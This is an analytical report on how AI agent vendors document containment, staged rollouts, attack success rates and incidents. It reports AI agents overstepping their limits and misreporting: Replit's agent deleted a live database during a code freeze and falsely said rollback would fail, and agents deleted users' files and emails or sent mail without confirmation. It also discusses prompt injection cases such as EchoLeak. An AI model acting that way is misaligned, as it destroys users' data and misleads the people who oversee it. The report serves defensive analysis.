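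Since 2 December, ChatGPT dots have been able to log in to websites with a user's saved passwords, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide from a consumer security site. The user approves the login first, but the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, which is one reason the details of approvals matter. OpenAI says that the AI model doesn't see the password when the dot logs in with the password manager 1Password.

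Hiding the password stops an attacker from copying it and using it elsewhere. But an attacker who takes control of a dot that is already signed in to a shop can place an order without the password. Protection then depends on the limits on what the dot can do in the account. The same applies to Muse, which can use credentials that are hidden from it. A containment statement should therefore specify how long a session lasts and which actions inside it need fresh approval.

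According to Xcelcor, OpenAI acknowledges that its defences make prompt injection from web pages less likely but can't rule it out. That is more useful than a general promise of security, but a buyer still can't tell whether one attack in ten or one in ten thousand would succeed.

Two months after the launch account, the new login feature also changed what a hijacked dot could do. Sheasha says that Meta's account describes Muse "at launch" and that the system will change. Both companies would need to update these documents each time they give their agents a new power, or the documents will soon make the products seem safer than they are.

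### Enterprise agents

Some enterprise vendors answer the same questions about their business agents in product documentation. Microsoft does so for its Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers keep cloud services running. The table compares this agent with the two consumer products on three items.

| Item | Muse | Dots | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation boundary | One virtual machine per user, with a container inside it for the agent | One computer per dot | A small virtual machine for the agent's tools, separate from its reasoning engine |
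| Network access | The Sentinel checks outgoing requests | The user can limit which websites a dot opens | A separate proxy checks and routes every outgoing request |
| Credentials | In storage outside the agent's container | With 1Password, hidden from the model | In a separate identity service |

Microsoft puts the main boundary in a different place from Meta. In Muse, the harness shares a container with the tools it runs, and Meta keeps the credentials and safety services outside that container to protect them. In the Azure agent, the tools run in their own virtual machine, and the reasoning engine communicates with it only through a fixed set of structured requests. This makes it harder for malicious code run by a tool to tamper with the harness. Neither arrangement stops prompt injection, because the model still has to read the text that tools return, and that text can contain planted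 instructions.

The Azure agent serves technical customers, who may expect this sort of documentation. HubSpot sells Breeze mainly to marketing and sales teams and publishes less detail. Of the seven items, HubSpot is clearest on approvals and defaults. For the boundary, a buyer has to rely on what Staufer and colleagues called a natural sandbox. It keeps the agent away from much of the internet, but not from the customer's own records, which are probably what an attacker wants.

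Salesforce's guardrail against prompt injection is a filter, which tries to stop the agent from following a bad instruction. A boundary, such as a sandbox, limits the damage if the agent follows one anyway. A vendor that publishes only a list of filters doesn't disclose what happens when those filters fail.

Some agent startups publish even less. Manus had public information under only one of the index's safety headings, so a buyer could have filled in very little of the list.

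The effort required is a poor excuse for most of these omissions. The startup with the invoice agent could complete the first five items in an afternoon, because its engineers chose the boundary, the network rules and the defaults when they built the product. Listing known gaps would take more thought and some courage. Only the test results need new work, and they are also the hardest item for a small company to borrow from its model supplier, because the supplier never tested the startup's harness.

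### Whether detail helps attackers

Vendors can reasonably argue for disclosing less about containment because attackers can read the documents too. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of detail.

The case for withholding details is strongest for filters and unfixed flaws. Someone who knows exactly which phrases or patterns a filter detects can rewrite an attack in private until it passes. Describing an unfixed hole in a sandbox would help attackers use it. Until a fix is out, the vendor's "known gaps" entry can state what an attacker could do without explaining how, and the vendor can add the method afterward.

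Naming the software behind a boundary also carries some risk. At least one of the flaws that Meta fixed before the launch was related to a weakness, made public in July, in widely used Linux virtualisation software. An attacker who knew that Muse ran on that software would have known to try that weakness first. But the software is common enough that an attacker might have guessed it anyway. Muse also lets users run programs on their virtual machines, so a curious user can probably learn a good deal about the container from inside it.

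Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in security engineering, a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the keys. The rule suits virtual machines, containers and credential stores, but it suits AI classifiers less well because nobody yet knows how to build one that withstands an attacker who can practise on an exact copy.

Meta named the tool that isolates the agent, listed some of the restrictions, and offered outsiders up to $300,000 to break the protections. This is some evidence that a large vendor can tolerate disclosure. Doing the same would be harder for a startup with four engineers, who might struggle to handle many reports in the first week.

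The argument hardly applies to the other entries on the list. An attacker who reads that payments above $500 need approval by default learns almost nothing useful that a trial account wouldn't show. An overall attack success rate also gives an attacker little help, because a rate of 9 in 400 doesn't show which nine attacks worked. It might encourage an attacker to keep trying, but it would be much more useful to the wholesaler, who could use it to set the payment limit.

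## What companies say about staged rollout

Meta's engineers found ways to escape Muse's virtual machine only weeks before its launch, and no company finds every flaw before launch. In a staged rollout, the remaining flaws can hurt a few thousand people at first instead of a few million. The company also learns how the agent handles real mailboxes and users who approve requests without reading them. But a stage only has these benefits if the company might actually halt the rollout at the end of it.

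Suppose the startup with the invoice agent published this plan before its first stage:

> Forty wholesalers will use the agent for eight weeks. The agent can draft any payment and can send payments under $200 to suppliers already on the customer's list. The company will count wrong payments, including those a clerk catches. It will open the agent to all customers if there are fewer than two wrong payments per 10,000 and fewer than 1% of attacks succeed on a named test. Otherwise it will extend the stage. The company can return every account to draft-only mode within an hour.

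The rollout plan covers group size, duration, the agent's permissions, what the company measures, the condition for advancing to the next stage, and how to roll back. Larger groups and longer stages can reveal rarer failures. Permissions matter because testing an agent that only drafts payments gives little evidence about one that sends them. The company has to publish the condition for advancing before the results come in, or it can call any result good enough.

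Rollback is harder for agents than for ordinary software because a company can restore an earlier version of an app, but it can't recall an email an agent has sent or, often, a payment it has made. So the company needs to specify which of the agent's powers it can switch off, and how fast.

### Stages and queues

Companies also limit access for reasons unrelated to safety. Always-on agents are expensive to run, so a company may admit users only as fast as it can add computing capacity. A waiting list can also be good publicity. Whatever the reason, outsiders see only that some people have the product and others are waiting for it.

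A staged rollout is a queue if the company only needs more chips to admit the next group. A queue still gives some protection, because fewer people use the product while engineers fix the early flaws. But it ends when the chips arrive, even if flaws remain.

### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's browser extension is the clearest case of a rollout staged for safety. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) discussed on 26 August, announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers to the expensive Max plan. Anthropic asked for trusted testers whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked Claude from some types of website, including financial services, and Claude normally asked before buying or publishing anything.

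In the same announcement, Anthropic reported results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the safety mitigations and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the new defences cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic measured the 11.2% rate in an experimental autonomous mode, so users who kept the default confirmations had some extra protection.

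Anthropic wanted to get these percentages "much closer to zero" before a wider release. It published this condition in advance and tied it to something it was measuring, but the condition is vague. Anthropic didn't give a threshold, a length for the pilot or a way to roll it back.

In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max users as a beta. By then it was testing with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards and 1.4% for the new Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote that even 1% was a meaningful risk. Anthropic saw the result before deciding that it was close enough, though a fair reader would probably accept 1.4% as "much closer to zero" than 11.2%.

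Anthropic made the extension generally available in 2026. Its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that by then no attack in an evaluation from the pilot succeeded against its newer models, so the company replaced that test with a harder one, using attacks from professional testers. On the new test, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time, while newer models with the current safeguards failed between 0% and 0.3%.

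Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 16.7% figure, the most informative in the series. Roughly the same model and safeguards scored 1.4% when Anthropic opened the beta. The two tests differ in more than the attacks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gap probably comes from better attackers. A promise to expand "when attack success falls below 1%" therefore means little unless the company names the test and keeps making it harder.

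Anthropic changed two things at once when it made its Claude extension generally available. Claude now approves its own actions when a classifier labels them safe, unless the user turns this off. Anthropic also recommends the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, although it had steered the pilot away from sensitive set-ups. If incidents rose afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the new permissions or the more sensitive uses were responsible.

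The announcement includes many test results but none from the pilot. It doesn't report how many people took part in the end, how many tasks they ran or how often something went wrong.

### Muse

Meta staged its rollout mostly inside the company. Employees used Muse from early 2026, and Sheasha admits that letting it run unattended with their inboxes "didn't always work out as planned". Meta acted on some of what it learned. It put off an April release to make Muse more secure. It also rolled back an internal experiment in which human contractors handled phone calls, after employees raised privacy concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

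Meta released Muse to the general public after a stage with employees and a private bug bounty. Fried (2026) wrote in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that Meta "dove head first into the consumer market". Within weeks, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that by 21 October, 43 days after the launch, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent. A quarter of them used it daily, and the average purchase was over $200.

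Osmonbekov also says that in the first week, Meta had to get Stripe, which processes Muse's payments, to raise its credit limits because people were buying more than either company had expected. Spending limits are a natural way to stage the rollout of an agent that shops, since they cap losses while the company learns.

Without a definition of Meta's "minimum bar" for release, outsiders can't tell whether 10 million users in six weeks was consistent with it.

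### Dots

OpenAI moved more slowly. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a gradual rollout of dots that began on 29 September with adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans. Pro, which starts at $100 a month, did not initially include dots in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Nine weeks later, on 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to those countries and to subscribers paying $20 a month.

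*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave two reasons for the limited start, which were that dots needed a lot of computing and that the company and its users would learn how people use them. The release in Europe was delayed because of regulatory approvals. In December, the company told journalists that its work with Pro users had made dots more reliable and capable, and that more efficient models allowed it to serve more people, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

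Reliability affects safety, so the staged rollout did more than manage demand. But neither Forlini nor Ortiz reports a failure rate or a reliability target that OpenAI had set itself in September. Efficiency is the reason most clearly linked to the timing. A month earlier, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business had told *Fortune* that a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency.

Dots also changed during those nine weeks. They launched on GPT-6 Astra, but in November, Forlini reports, OpenAI began sending some tasks to models that need less computing, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra. Dots gained the ability to sign in to websites on the same day that $20 subscribers got access. Those subscribers therefore got a different combination of models and abilities from the one Pro users had tried in October, and the attack success rate depends on that combination.

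OpenAI can stop a release for safety reasons. TechSpot reports that the day before dots launched, OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised concerns about its behaviour. Dots launched on the older model instead. OpenAI's safety chief said Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to balance against the risk of unauthorised actions.

OpenAI published a more definite schedule for business customers. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's help pages, describes an administrators' preview from 4 to 18 November. During the preview, employees could use dots only if an administrator enabled them for their role. Dots would then become available to everyone in the organisation unless an administrator opted out. The date of the switch may have moved. Ortiz gives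 13 January, but OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes dots as already enabled by default on 2 December.

A date is a precise condition for moving to the next stage, and it helps administrators plan, but it arrives whatever happens during the preview. A careful customer could use those two weeks to run its own stage, enabling dots for one team and reading the logs. The switch also has less immediate effect than it might seem, because each employee still has to create a dot before it can do anything.

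### Instinct

Instinct is a startup that sells a personal agent with its own phone number and email address. It was "still in early access" when it raised $1 billion in September 2026, according to *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (Dotson, 2026). New users needed an invitation code. Yet the number of users was growing by 10% to 11% a day, according to the introduction to Huxiu's interview with its founder, Noah Shinn, *对话Instinct创始人* (2026). The introduction doesn't give a source for that figure.

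A user base that grows 10% a day doubles about once a week and grows seventeenfold in a month. Invitation codes let a company limit its growth, but a company growing at that rate is hardly using them to do so. The codes could be for safety, publicity or controlling costs. Cost is at least plausible, because Shinn expects always-on agents to need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as chatbots that wait for a question.

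Shinn also says that ordinary users typically take two to three weeks to hand over access to a bank card, email or a full calendar. If Instinct keeps growing at the same rate and nobody leaves, about three quarters of its users at any moment will have joined within the last two weeks. Most of its experience would then come from people who haven't yet given it anything very sensitive. By the time one group of users connects its bank cards, Instinct would have four to seven times as many users as when that group joined.

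Of these four companies, Anthropic has the clearest record of tying a wider release to a safety measure in advance. OpenAI gave its business customers a date. The public accounts of Muse, Instinct and the consumer version of dots mostly explain growth in terms of demand, cost or general improvement.

### What a clean preview can rule out

Suppose a company does everything right and its preview ends without a single incident. That still leaves room for a surprisingly high incident rate.

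If each task independently goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

A preview the size of Anthropic's pilot, with 1,000 users doing 20 tasks each, produces 20,000 tasks. Even if all of them finish without an incident, the true rate could still be 3 in 20,000, which is 1,500 incidents a day at 10 million tasks a day. Muse could plausibly reach that volume, because it would need only a quarter of its 10 million users to give it four tasks a day each.

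| Clean tasks in the preview | Upper bound on the rate | Possible incidents per day at 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1,500 |
| 200,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 150 |
| 2 million | 1.5 in 1 million | 15 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the preview can't show that. 1,000 users doing 20 tasks every day would need about four years to reach the last row.

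Expanding in small steps helps more than running a long first stage. After a stage with no incidents, the number of incidents in the next could be up to about three times the factor by which the number of tasks grows. If the tasks double, that means up to about six incidents. Going straight from 20,000 tasks to 10 million multiplies them by 500, which gives the figure of 1,500. Outsiders therefore need to know the size of each stage, and they learn very little from the phrase "a limited preview."

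The formula also gives too low a bound when incidents go unnoticed or unreported. It counts a task as clean if nothing went wrong, but a company only knows that nobody reported a problem. If users notice and report one incident in ten, the bound is ten times as high.

Tasks from the same user also aren't fully independent. If a failure depends on something about the user, such as an instruction in the agent's memory not to ask for confirmation, twenty tasks from one person are closer to one observation than to twenty. The evidence is then 1,000 users with no failures, so the upper bound is 3 affected users in 1,000, or as many as 30,000 people among 10 million users.

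### Attackers arrive with scale

The calculation assumes that tasks after the launch are like tasks in the preview. That may be roughly true for accidents, but it is almost certainly false for attacks, because attackers have so little to gain during a preview. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page has almost no chance of reaching one of 1,000 testers, and even less if the testers avoid banking sites. Attackers have much more reason to try after the launch, when ten million users let an agent spend $200 at a time.

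The rate of successful attacks is the share of tasks that include an attack multiplied by the share of attacks that work. Suppose that 11.2% of attacks work, as in Anthropic's first tests, and that one task in 100,000 includes an attack during the preview. The agent would face 0.2 attacks on average in 20,000 tasks, so the preview would have about a 98% chance of ending without a successful one. If the product then becomes popular and one task in 100 includes an attack, there would be about 11,200 successful attacks a day at 10 million tasks a day. That is more than seven times the supposed upper bound, even though each attack is no more likely to work than it was in the preview.

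The jump from 1.4% to 16.7% on Anthropic's harder test suggests that attackers also improve with practice. Deliberate attacks on the agent therefore give better evidence of its security than a preview without incidents, however large. A preview is better for finding the accidents and odd habits that testers wouldn't think to simulate, so a company needs to publish results from both.

Successful attacks also tend to come in bunches. An attacker who finds wording that works can send it to every user the same afternoon, so a month's worth of incidents could happen before anyone at the company reads the first complaint. The time it takes the company to switch off payments for everyone then matters as much as the average rate, and Anthropic's three announcements about its extension don't disclose that time.

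## Incidents and who made them public

Outsiders can use failures after release to check what a launch document said. In the cases below, the first public account usually came from a customer, a security researcher or a journalist rather than the vendor. The cases cover only products that people were using or trying out, so they exclude the lab models that entered outside systems during tests in 2026.

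### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs apps. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using it for a 12-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, then told him that a rollback wouldn't work. He recovered the data by hand, Fortune (2025) reported.

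Lemkin posted about the deletion on X on 18 July (SFist, 2025). He could see the damage himself, so the delay between the deletion and his post was probably short. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied two days later in a post that began "We saw Jason's post." According to NDTV, Masad offered a refund, promised a postmortem and said that Replit had begun separating development databases from live ones. Replit also improved its rollback system and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing code. SaaStr says on its own site that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain its false answer about the rollback.

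Two months earlier, Replit (2025) had announced security scans, previews of earlier versions of an app and a "time travel" feature. These help users find flaws in their code or look back at older versions, but none of them keeps an agent away from live data. Lemkin needed to know that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database by default. Replit could have disclosed this in one line of a containment statement, without any test results.

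Some experimental evidence supports blaming the shared database. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild reported incidents offline, each with a matched version that lacked only the suspected cause. In the Replit case, five models from 2026 wiped the live records in about half of the sessions when the agent's tests used the live database. When the tests used a temporary database, the records survived in all 15 sessions. The researchers didn't have Replit's logs, so the experiment can't show what happened in Lemkin's session, but it does suggest that newer models alone would not have removed the risk. Replit says its agent now reads the live data of most apps through a read-only copy.

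### Flaws that researchers found in Comet and Copilot

Comet is a browser agent from the search startup Perplexity. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to attack it with prompt injection. Comet could follow text on a malicious web page as if it were a command, and certain links could make it extract data from the user's connected services. Staufer and colleagues give the year but don't say how long Perplexity knew about the flaws before the public did. They found no safety evaluation or third-party testing for Comet, which had the highest level of autonomy in their index. Users therefore had no published failure rate to compare the flaws with.

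Microsoft 365 Copilot is an enterprise assistant that reads a company's mail and documents. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make it leak confidential data, even if the user clicked on nothing in the message. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, after the researchers reported it, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

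Researchers had described this kind of attack in 2023, so a careful buyer could have known that an assistant that reads email from strangers was vulnerable to it, but not that Copilot had this particular vulnerability.

The public advisories on EchoLeak describe the outcome but not why Copilot obeyed the email. Ezell and colleagues could only list possible reasons, such as that Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or recognised that it wasn't one and complied anyway. Without knowing the reason, outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft removed the cause or only blocked one version of the attack.

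Ezell and colleagues don't give a discovery date for EchoLeak. Kumar and colleagues' annual counts don't show how long flaws stayed open either, because they group events by year of disclosure.

### OpenClaw and its add-ons

Early in 2026, security researchers found malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, the open-source agent on which Meta modelled Muse. An add-on gives an agent a new ability, and a malicious one can misuse any access the user has granted. The attacker doesn't have to break out of a sandbox, because the user installs the attacker's software.

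Current models often cause harm when a tool or package is malicious or changes after the user has approved it. Wang and colleagues tested five models on 13 replications of such incidents. The models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, the highest rates for any cause, and in none of the control sessions. A buyer would need to know who checks the tools and packages and whether an approved one can change later. One defence is to tie the approval to the exact contents of the tool or package, so that any change requires a new approval.

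OpenClaw also caused a loss without any attacker. A user had told an OpenClaw assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. The inbox was long, and when the assistant condensed its working context to save space, it lost that instruction. It then deleted more than 200 emails. A permission setting in the mail service would have remained in place after the condensing.

### Muse, Instinct and Claude Code in 2026

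On 21 September 2026, 13 days after Muse's launch, the security researcher Patrick Wardle published a flaw in its Mac app. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the flaw let malware already running on a Mac steal the token that controls the user's agent. Wardle demonstrated it by having a hijacked Muse session report the location of a linked iPhone. No fix existed when he published, but within a day Meta released one that removed an undocumented setting from the app. People had already downloaded Muse 2.5 million times.

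On launch day, Meta warned that Muse would make mistakes and that attackers would target it through the data it reads. Wardle's attack came through the user's computer instead. In the launch account, Sheasha lists the iPhone and Android apps and the web version as the ways to connect to a user's virtual machine, but not the Mac app. The virtual machine could have worked as described and still carried out commands from an intruder who had the user's token.

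Four days after Wardle's disclosure, The Information reported the virtual machine flaw that an outside researcher had submitted to Meta's bug bounty. Meta had not disclosed it. Seventeen days after the launch, Reuters reported that the company was adding a clearer safety warning inside Muse. Vendors can keep bug bounty reports from users. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how researchers combined several more flaws in November so that a single malicious web page could expose a user's private chats.

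While the startup Instinct's agent was still in private access, testers reported that they couldn't at first delete Gmail data it had indexed, that it kept summarising a disconnected inbox, and that it sent emails without explicit confirmation. ClawBeat's *Instinct’s powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026) describes these complaints, but it is an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report from August, so some details may be inaccurate.

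Instinct's terms of service allowed the agent to enter binding agreements for its users and gave the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to use their material for training. Users can learn from such terms which rights they have given away, but not reliably whether the disconnect button works.

Even the best-documented product in the AI Agent Index had a serious accident. In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 folders that were pointers to his working files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") reports that the agent followed the pointers while cleaning up and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. It told the developer straight away, and he then described the incident on Reddit. According to a summary of the replies there, commenters mostly blamed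 him for neglecting basic precautions such as backups. His post later disappeared, so anyone checking the case has to rely on other people's accounts.

### What the collections count

The eight agents in the AI Agent Index with known incidents or reported security concerns are Claude Code, ChatGPT, Manus, Gemini Enterprise, Microsoft Copilot Studio, ServiceNow's agents, Opera Neon and Comet. Staufer and colleagues write that documented security incidents are concentrated in browser agents. The eight include two of the five browser agents, three of the twelve chat agents and three of the thirteen enterprise agents, so the claim is true by share, but only just. One more report about an enterprise product, or one fewer about a browser, would change the comparison considerably.

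Larger collections cover AI in general. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) combined the 1,505 records then in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers compile from public reports, with 2,249 from a similar collection, AIAAIC. The study searched them for incidents involving agents and removed duplicates and unsuitable cases. That left 695 incidents, fewer than one in five of the original records.

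The OECD's monitor groups news articles and uses AI to summarise and label them. It is useful for finding events, but its labels need checking. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. Another entry, *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents*, classifies news about research from Cambridge, MIT and others as a "hazard", meaning something that could plausibly lead to an incident. A search can therefore return research on missing safety documents as well as incidents such as the database deletion.

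Kumar and colleagues built a registry specifically for agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates and sorted the resulting 487 records by how each event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw or threat disclosed by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
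| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The last two rows make up 59% of the registry but contain only five cases of real harm. Researchers mostly publish weaknesses because that is what they look for, while customers publish losses.

The two groups also report different dangers. Wang and colleagues analysed 199 incidents, including 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products. Of those attacks, 76 used prompt injection. Only two of the 72 incidents that harmed someone in practice used it, and 62 had no attacker. The most common harm was lost data, as in the Replit and Claude Code cases.

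Attackers' choice of methods probably explains some of this contrast. Studies cited in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, to sophisticated attacks on AI models. But some of the contrast must arise because certain harms are easier for victims to notice. A user notices a missing database, but may never learn that an agent sent a confidential file to a stranger. The figure of two cases out of 72 therefore probably understates the share of real harm that involves prompt injection.

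Even so, the contrast is a problem for launch documents that concentrate on prompt injection. A filter that looks for planted instructions won't catch an agent that deletes the wrong thing during an ordinary task. In the replications, requiring a user to confirm actions prevented the harm. However, the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for, and a tired person would be less careful.

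These collections also depend on the quality of the original reports. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source they could find. They confirmed 168 as they stood and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. One of the two conflicting records was about a Swedish reality series, a story covered in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026). The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. News reports can also link an incident to the wrong company. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly describes the coding tool Cursor as operated by Anthropic, a separate company.

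### Why incident counts don't give failure rates

The number of incidents the public hears about is roughly

*reported incidents = N × p × d × r*

where *N* is the number of tasks, *p* the chance that a task goes wrong, *d* the share of failures that someone notices and *r* the share of noticed failures that someone makes public. A buyer wants to know *p*. The collections contain only the product.

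Suppose two vendors each run 10 million tasks and one task in 100,000 goes wrong, so each has 100 incidents. The first keeps good logs, notices 80 of its incidents and publishes 60. The second relies on complaints, and its customers notice 20 incidents and post about three. The first vendor's agent appears to be twenty times less safe, although the two agents are equally safe and the first vendor's customers are much better informed.

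Known incidents are one of the AI Agent Index's eight safety headings, so Claude Code has information under all eight only because someone reported an incident or concern.

The figures also depend on who publishes incidents. A single independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Real harm occurred in 24% of those records, but that share rises to 31% without the site and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues point out that people seldom report controls that worked, and they warn against using their counts to rank vendors. Their employer sells security products for agents, so it has no obvious commercial reason to understate the risk.

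Comparisons between types of agent have the same problem. Real harm appears in 54% of the registry's records on fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those on agents that need approval. This gap mostly reflects where the records came from, so it isn't strong evidence for approval steps. Only two of the 25 records on agents that need approval came from actual use, and the rest came from researchers and vendors looking for flaws.

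Trends are just as hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues count 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, a sevenfold rise in the monthly average. Agents may have made more mistakes, journalists may have taken more interest, or more customers may have used agents. If people gave agents ten times as many tasks per month in 2026, the number of incidents per task fell. Vendors don't publish how many tasks their agents run, so outsiders can't calculate that rate.

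Individual cases are more useful than totals for checking the claims in a launch document. If a company promises that its agent cannot touch live data, one verified deletion of that data disproves the claim, however many tasks the agent has run. Other vendors can also learn what to test from a well-described case.

### What an incident report needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups, and one incident can involve all three. System factors include training, the developer's standing instructions and the harness. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, interpret, decide or act correctly. The term does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

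They then work out what an investigator would need in order to tell these causes apart. They separate what belongs in the report from more sensitive material that the company should keep and show to investigators on request. The last column applies their scheme to a $400 payment that the invoice agent sent to a fraudster.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators | What it could settle |
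|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted record of the relevant inputs and actions | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and harness, with times and the model's reasoning | Whether an email contained a planted instruction or the agent misread a genuine invoice |
| System documentation and access | The exact model and product version, with links to public documentation | Change logs, harness code and a way to run the case again | Whether last week's update caused the error |
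| Tools | Each tool's name, version and abilities | Every attempted action, the access behind it and any errors | Whether the payment service should have held the transfer |

Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, say reports of security incidents should also record what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, how much autonomy it had by design and in practice, and on whose authority it acted. The memory record could matter most for the invoice agent. If a clerk told it in March to stop asking for confirmation, a log that starts with the bad payment in April would omit the cause.

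An agent's own explanation can't replace these records. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and Wang and colleagues judged harm from the final state of files, databases and accounts because agents misreport their actions.

Public incident records rarely contain this information. Kumar and colleagues couldn't establish the level of tool access in any of their 487 records, and in 390 they couldn't tell from the sources whether a safeguard had worked.

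A short report could fill much of the gap. The startup might publish this one:

> On 3 April the agent paid a forged invoice for $400. An email contained a planted instruction to change a supplier's bank details. The customer was running version 2.3 with default settings. The payment service did not hold the transfer because it was under the $500 approval limit. Our agents have processed 212,000 invoices since January. We searched the logs for similar changes and found no others. Since 5 April, the payment service has held every first payment to a new account.

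The number of invoices and the description of the search matter as much as the account of the error, because they let a buyer begin to estimate the error rate and judge how hard the company looked for other failures.

The startup may lack some of the evidence for such a report, because the lab may hold the only record of the model's reasoning. Some labs also agree not to store certain customers' data, which protects privacy but can make a full investigation impossible. Where EU law requires logs, they must be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory could go unnoticed for longer than that.

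Publishing an agent's complete incident logs would create risks. The logs of an agent that reads mail contain other people's mail, and an attacker might provoke an incident in the hope that the report would reveal a competitor's secrets. These risks justify keeping the complete logs for investigators, but companies should still publish a summary. The EU's duty to report serious incidents isn't enough by itself, because it covers providers of high-risk AI systems and applies only when harm occurs. It would not apply to a flaw like EchoLeak, which researchers reported before anyone documented harm to a customer.

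## Frontier lab system cards and the laws that require them

Frontier labs' system cards include much of what agent companies leave off their launch pages, such as failure rates, known weaknesses and sometimes the findings of outside testers. California and the EU already require labs to publish or file documents of this kind, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027. These laws mostly don't cover companies that build products on a lab's model, so buyers of those products need to know how much of the model's system card still applies.

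### The ChatGPT agent card

OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July, the day the product launched. It is one of the very few system cards about an agent. ChatGPT Agent browses the web, runs code and reads files from a user's connected accounts.

The card begins with ordinary model tests, such as whether the agent produces hateful or illegal content. The agent scored close to 100% on most of the standard set, which OpenAI admits has become too easy to be informative. The results on risks specific to the agent are more useful. For five of these risks, OpenAI compares the new agent with Operator, its earlier browser agent.

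| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3 model) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages | 95% | 89% |
| Resisted attacks that tried to leak data from the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Resisted attacks that told it to fetch private data and leak it | 67% | 75% |
| Asked the user before an action that needed confirmation | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 98% |

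The new agent did worse than the old one on four of the five, and a third of the attacks in the middle row succeeded. These numbers would not help market the agent. VentureBeat cited the 95% as a sign of significant security improvements, which shows how easily a reader can pick out the best figure from a card.

OpenAI notes that the prompt injection scores measure only the model, without the filters and confirmations around it. The attack success rate for the whole product was probably lower, but that part of the card doesn't give it. Some of the other tests were small. The agent passed all eight manual tests of whether it would share sensitive data by mistake, but by the formula for clean previews, eight passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

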